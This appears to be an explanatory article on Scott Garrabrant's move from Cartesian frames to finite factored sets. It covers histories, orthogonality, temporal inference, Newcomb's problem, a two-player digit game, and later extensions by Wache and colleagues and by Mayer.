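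In a comment under the post, Garrabrant sketches another approach that might recover more of the order. He treats partitions as questions and considers pairs where some subagent can choose the answer to one while observing the answer to the other. If a subagent can do this for two partitions, some subagent can also do it for coarser ones, so the interesting pairs are those in which neither partition can be made finer without making the other coarser. Garrabrant thinks the frontier formed by these pairs "looks a lot like time".

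In the digit game, the later Yosef can choose the third digit while observing the first two, but no subagent of Yosef can choose the first digit while observing the second. This difference is the part of the order that the theorem does not settle.

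## Why did Garrabrant turn to finite factored sets, and what carried over?

In a comment under *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant wrote that much of what he wanted from frames was connected to time, and that he had "only really touched the surface of that". Externalizing was his favourite approach so far, and he offered an alternative, the frontier between how finely a subagent can choose and how finely it can observe. A commenter asked whether "could choose" a partition meant that the agent can control every part or only ensure every part, then worked out that it makes almost no difference, because an agent that can ensure each of two or more parts can rule out any one of them by ensuring another. The two readings differ only for the partition whose single part is W, which no agent can rule out.

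Garrabrant told Filan in 2021 that he had finished the Cartesian frames series dissatisfied, because it took the function from A × E to W as given. Calling A × E a product implies that one can change the agent's part while holding the environment's part fixed, and vice versa. He wanted to know what this independence consists of.

As a bare set, the four worlds in the umbrella example (ur, us, nr and ns) fit into a 2-by-2 table in three ways. The rows and columns can be any two of "umbrella?", "weather?" and "does the umbrella match the rain?". A frame starts from one of these tables, but nothing in the frame explains why that table is the right one.

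### Causal loops

Garrabrant also had an older motive. In MIRI's *Saving Time*, a May 2021 preamble to the new theory, he explained that he had spent several years trying to rid time of the causal loops that decision problems seem to create. He again described time as a ritual, now one in which "opportunities are destroyed and knowledge is created".

His example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers you a closed box and a second box that visibly holds $1,000. It has put a lot of money in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and almost nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Physically, the predictor fills the box before you choose. The choice can also seem to come first, because the contents depend on what you will choose, but accepting both orders creates a loop.

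Garrabrant proposes distinguishing an action from a less detailed version of it. The less detailed version, an abstract model of what you will do, comes before the box is filled, and the action in full physical detail comes after. He told Filan that the basic version of the problem contains no true loop, because "what you do" can sit at a single point in logical time and determine both the box's contents and your choice. A loop could arise when you can also partly simulate the predictor, and so learn what it predicts about the choice you are making. Such a prediction has to omit details, because your whole computation cannot fit inside itself.

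Pearl's causal diagrams do not handle this well. The abstract version of an action is a function of the detailed version, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to abstract, but Garrabrant needed the opposite order.

### Histories and the order of time

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaces the diagram with a set written as a product. A *factorization* of a finite set S is a collection of partitions of S, each with at least two parts, such that if you pick one part from each partition, the parts you picked always have exactly one element in common. These partitions are called *factors*, and S together with its factors is a *finite factored set*. A set can have many factorizations. For example, a set of eight elements, such as the three-digit binary numbers, has 1,681.

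The factors play the role of independent sources of variation, and the other definitions follow from them:

- The *history* of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines which part of X one is in.
- X and Y are *orthogonal* if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and *strictly before* Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that h(X) lacks.

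"Before" here includes "at the same time", since two partitions may have the same history.

A smallest set exists because if two sets of factors C and D each determine X, so do the factors they share. Suppose s and t agree on the shared factors, and let m be the element that agrees with s on C and with t on every other factor. Then m lies in the same part of X as s because they agree on C, and in the same part as t because they agree on D. So s and t lie in the same part. The proof depends on m existing, which is guaranteed because the factors in a factorization can be combined freely.

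Time can also be defined from orthogonality alone, with X before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If h(X) contained a factor that h(Y) lacks, that factor would be orthogonal to Y but not to X. Garrabrant had been looking for this link between time and the independence assumed in a frame.

The definition also orders abstract and detailed versions of a question the way he wanted. Any factors that determine the answer to the detailed version also determine the answer to the abstract one, so a coarser partition is never later than a finer one.

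A simple model of Newcomb's problem has one factor for whether you take one box or two, and another for which hand you use. The contents of the closed box depend only on the first factor, while your detailed action depends on both. The contents are therefore strictly before the detailed action and simultaneous with the choice of one box or two, and there is no loop. This result depends on how much detail the description of the box includes. If the predictor also picks the banknotes at random, the exact contents depend on a factor that your detailed action doesn't depend on, and neither comes before the other. Whether the box holds a lot of money is still strictly before the detailed action.

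### The digit game with five factors

Factoring the eight numbers in the Yosef and Zoe example by their digits would not work, because it would make the digits independent even though Zoe can copy Yosef. In *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time* (2021), Garrabrant instead uses a *factored set model*. He factors a larger set and maps it to the observed outcomes, so different situations can have the same outcome.

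Here the larger set consists of the 32 cells of Yosef's original table. Five binary factors identify a cell:

- Yosef's first digit
- what Zoe writes after a 0
- what Zoe writes after a 1
- what Yosef writes last if Zoe wrote 0
- what Yosef writes last if Zoe wrote 1

The first digit has one factor in its history. The second digit depends on the first digit and on Zoe's two replies, so its history has three factors. The third digit depends on all five factors. Each history strictly contains the one before, so ordering the digits by their histories gives the order in which the players write them.

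If the row and the column are the only factors, the order of the digits is incomplete. The first digit depends only on the row, but the second and third each depend on both the row and the column, so they count as simultaneous. This happens because a row combines what Yosef does before Zoe's move with what he does after it.

If Yosef's last digit can depend on both earlier digits, he has four replies to choose instead of two, one for each combination of the earlier digits. There are then seven factors, and the histories of the three digits contain 1, 3 and 7 of them. Yosef can choose the four replies in sixteen ways, which are the sixteen options of the later Yosef after externalizing.

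The theorem about control and observation also held for chains of partitions that settle the digits in the wrong order. Histories distinguish these chains. With five factors, the history of the partition at each stage has the following size:

| order in which the digits are settled | nothing settled | one digit | two digits | all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first, second, third** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
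| **second, first, third** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **third, second, first** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last chain, settling the third digit already involves every factor, so the remaining stages are not later in time. The middle chain produced the same frames as the true one, but here its first two digits are settled at the same time.

This order comes from the choice of factors, which already describe which digit responds to which. One could equally build a model in which the third digit is a factor, the second responds to the third, and the first responds to the second. The first digit's history would then have 5 factors, the second's 3, and the third's 1.

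We can sometimes use probabilities to choose between such models. Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The same holds for conditional orthogonality and conditional independence, so observed independence is evidence about the partitions' histories.

Suppose Zoe can only copy or negate Yosef's digit, and chooses which without regard to what it is. Whether the digits match is then independent of the first digit. If that independence is not a coincidence, the history of the first digit and the history of the match share no factors. But the second digit and the match together determine the first digit, so every factor in the first digit's history must be in the history of the second digit or of the match. None is in the history of the match, so all are in the history of the second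 digit, which means that the first digit is before the second.

The argument depends on the assumption that the independence is not a coincidence. If Yosef's digit is 0 exactly half the time, the second digit is also independent of whether they match, and the same argument would wrongly put the second digit before the first. A slight bias in Yosef's choice removes this second independence.

In the full game, where Zoe has all four strategies, this kind of evidence cannot determine the order. The forward and reversed five-factor models allow the same probability distributions over the eight numbers, those in which the first and third digits are independent given the second. By Garrabrant's theorem, the two models also have the same orthogonalities between questions about the numbers. So the modeller still has to supply the order in this game, but can infer part of it from the data in the game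 with the restricted Zoe.

### What carried over from frames

A Cartesian frame is in effect a factored set model with two factors, except that the factored set model does not record which factor is the agent. A multiplicative subagent corresponds to a model with three factors, the sets X, Y and Z in its definition. So in the post, Garrabrant was already dividing an agent's choice into independent factors to describe time.

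Garrabrant came even closer to the later theory in a comment under the post, where he suggested studying frames in which each world fills a rectangle of the table, so that if a₀·e₀ and a₁·e₁ are the same world, a₀·e₁ is that world too. Yosef's table has this property. For example, 000 fills the four cells where the rows "0, then 0" and "0, then copy" meet the columns "Zoe writes 0" and "Zoe copies". The light with two switches lacks the property, because it is on only in two diagonally opposite cells.

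Rectangles became essential for defining histories under a condition. The two switches are independent, but once we learn that the light is on, the position of one reveals the position of the other. So, given that the light is on, the history of each switch must include both. In general, a set of factors can serve as a conditional history only if the condition does not tie those factors to the rest, which means the condition must be a rectangle with one side for those factors and the other for the rest. Two partitions are orthogonal given an event if their histories under that condition have no factor in common.

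Garrabrant used conditional orthogonality to redefine observation. Let A be the partition that represents an agent's choice. The agent observes an event if

- A is orthogonal to whether the event happens;
- given that the event does not happen, A is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about.

The agent can then safely assume that the event happens, because its choice cannot affect whether the event happens and makes no difference if it doesn't. To observe a partition, an agent must be divisible into subagents that each observe a different part. In the umbrella frame with a window, one subagent decides what to do in rain and the other what to do in sun.

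This definition gives the same results as the post for the digit game. Yosef as a whole does not observe the second digit, because that digit's history includes his own first digit. His two final replies together do observe it, because neither is in the second digit's history, his reply to a 0 has no effect if Zoe writes 1, and his reply to a 1 has no effect if she writes 0. Externalizing is no longer necessary, since one can pick out the later Yosef directly as a pair of factors.

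The new definition also explains why some apparent observations are unsafe to rely on. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, you can see their contents, but the contents still depend on your choice, so the first condition fails. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you only if you would have paid on tails. You do not observe tails in Garrabrant's sense, because the second condition fails when your choice also matters on heads.

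Agents were harder to carry over. Garrabrant suggested to Filan that C is a subagent of D if C's choice is orthogonal to the world once we know D's choice. An example is a team whose internal discussions affect the outside only through its official decisions. This definition is symmetric between C and the world, unlike the definition of subagents in frames, and he allowed that something might have been lost. He also said he felt more confused than before about what an agent is. His usual short definition was that agency is time travel, since an agent acts because of future consequences, but the new theory was meant to remove time travel.

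In 2021 Garrabrant wrote that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, whereas the Cartesian frame paradigm "mostly fails at this goal". In "Time in Cartesian Frames", an earlier moment always corresponds to a coarser partition, so refinement is the only temporal relation available. Factored sets keep the rule that a coarser partition is never later than one that refines it, but they can also compare partitions when neither refines the other, such as the partitions by first and third digit in the digit game. The post already used partitions and divided an agent into factors, but it had no equivalent of histories.

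### Later work on factored sets

In *Factored Space Models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues restate the theory in terms of random variables and call its order *structural time*. They also show how to turn a causal diagram into a factored set, in which each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. For a chain of three binary variables, this gives 1 + 2 + 2 factors, the same five as in the digit game. They prove that one variable in a diagram is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before the other in structural time.

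Factored sets can also represent cases that causal diagrams cannot. One example involves a list of measurements, their average, and a noisy reading of the average. Once we know either the list or the average, the other gives no further information about the reading. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues show that no causal diagram captures exactly these independences, because the average is a function of the list. In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant had described this difficulty with representing abstract and detailed versions of the same thing.

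Garrabrant had also hoped that a version with infinitely many factors could describe continuous time. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, extends histories and the main theorem to infinitely many factors and to continuous variables. The extension needs a reference distribution to specify which events have probability zero. Mayer shows why with two continuous variables and a condition that always leaves four possible points, arranged in a rectangle. Given the condition, the variables are dependent if the probability is spread evenly over the whole space but independent if it is spread evenly over just four such points, so no single history fits both cases.

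The theory has not been extended to continuous time, and Mayer considers it unclear how to do so. Mayer thinks it highly likely that the theory extends to processes with separate steps, where one can change the probabilities of one step and leave the others alone. In a continuous process the probabilities depend on one another, so changing only the transition between two moments can destroy the Markov property, which is that the future depends on the past only through the present.

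Both papers build on Garrabrant's 2021 work on factored sets, and neither cites his work on Cartesian frames. They develop the 2021 work's account of independence and causal order, but not its account of what an agent can observe.
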